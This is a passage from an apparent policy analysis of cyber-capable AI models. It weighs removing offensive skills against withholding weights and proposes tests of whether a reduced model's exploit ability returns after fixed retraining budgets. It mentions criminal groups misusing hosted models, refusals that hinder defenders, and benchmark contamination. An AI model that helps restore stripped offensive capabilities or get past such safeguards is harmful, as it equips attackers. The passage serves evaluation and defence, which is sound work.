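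Removal is still the most promising of the three measures for a company that wants to keep publishing weights, because it is the only one that could keep working after the weights are released. Nobody has yet shown publicly that it does so in the new Chinese models.

### Withholding the weights

If the developer keeps the weights private, users can't alter them unless someone steals them or the developer offers retraining as a service. The developer also keeps control of the model after release, which neither of the other measures allows.

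Misuse can continue even when a developer withholds a model's weights. The groups that used Claude Code and ChatGPT never had the weights. Withholding them gives the company a chance to detect such groups and cut them off, but that depends on how closely it monitors use. A Chinese developer that withheld its weights but barely monitored its online service would give foreign victims little extra protection. State hackers in China might not fear a ban if the developer felt unable to refuse the agencies behind them.

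Developers can also train a rival model on the outputs of one whose weights are private. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2, an open model, on the outputs of the American models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the claim remains unproven.

Withholding a model's weights hurts defenders more than any other measure. A firm that isn't allowed to send its source code to an outside company can't use the model at all. Anyone investigating an attack may run into refusals when they most need help, as Hugging Face did, unless they already have trusted access.

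Withholding a model makes most sense when it is clearly more dangerous than anything already available for download. DeepSeek's new policy roughly follows this logic. If criminals can already download an equally capable model from Z.ai, keeping a second one private barely hinders them and deprives defenders of a useful tool.

### A test for reduced models

A company that publishes a model with reduced offensive skills could show that the reduction lasts by letting independent testers try to reverse it before release. None of the outside tests described above did this for Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, and Anthropic altered a model whose developer had never claimed to have removed its offensive skills. DeepSeek's plan to test candidate models with its online protections switched off is a useful start, but it doesn't cover the case where someone retrains the model.

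A convincing test would need two versions of the same model, one with its offensive ability reduced and one without that change. Testers would first measure how well each version finds flaws, builds exploits and does defensive work such as repairing code and investigating an attack. The results would show how much offensive ability the developer had removed and how much the removal had weakened the model's defensive work.

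Next, the testers would try to restore the lost ability with several fixed budgets, perhaps $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 of computing, plus a set number of days of expert work. After each attempt they would rerun the exploit tasks. They would also run them with the model given reference material and ordinary security tools, because real attackers have both.

Suppose the full model solves 40 of 100 exploit tasks and the reduced one solves 5. If the reduced model solves 38 after $1,000 of retraining, the developer has achieved almost nothing. If it solves only 8 after $10,000 of retraining but 35 after $100,000, the reduction would stop many criminals but few states. The developer could publish that result without revealing how the testers retrained the model.

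The testers would also need to compare the reduced model with another open model. If retraining the reduced model costs $50,000 but an attacker can download an equally capable one for free, the attacker won't bother retraining. The reduction wouldn't yet make anyone safer, but it might still be worth keeping because other developers could copy it.

The testers should also use private code or flaws discovered after the model's training ended. Irregular's findings show that a model may have memorised a public project well enough to identify what the testers changed, and OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included ExploitBench answers. The testers should agree the pass mark in advance and choose the retraining methods themselves, because a developer will tend to test against attacks it has already prepared for.

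AISI or CAISI could run such a test on Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro if the developers supplied the unreduced versions, which they may be reluctant to give to a foreign government. A Chinese institute could run the test instead. Foreign users would have more reason to believe its results if outsiders could download the reduced weights and repeat the retraining.
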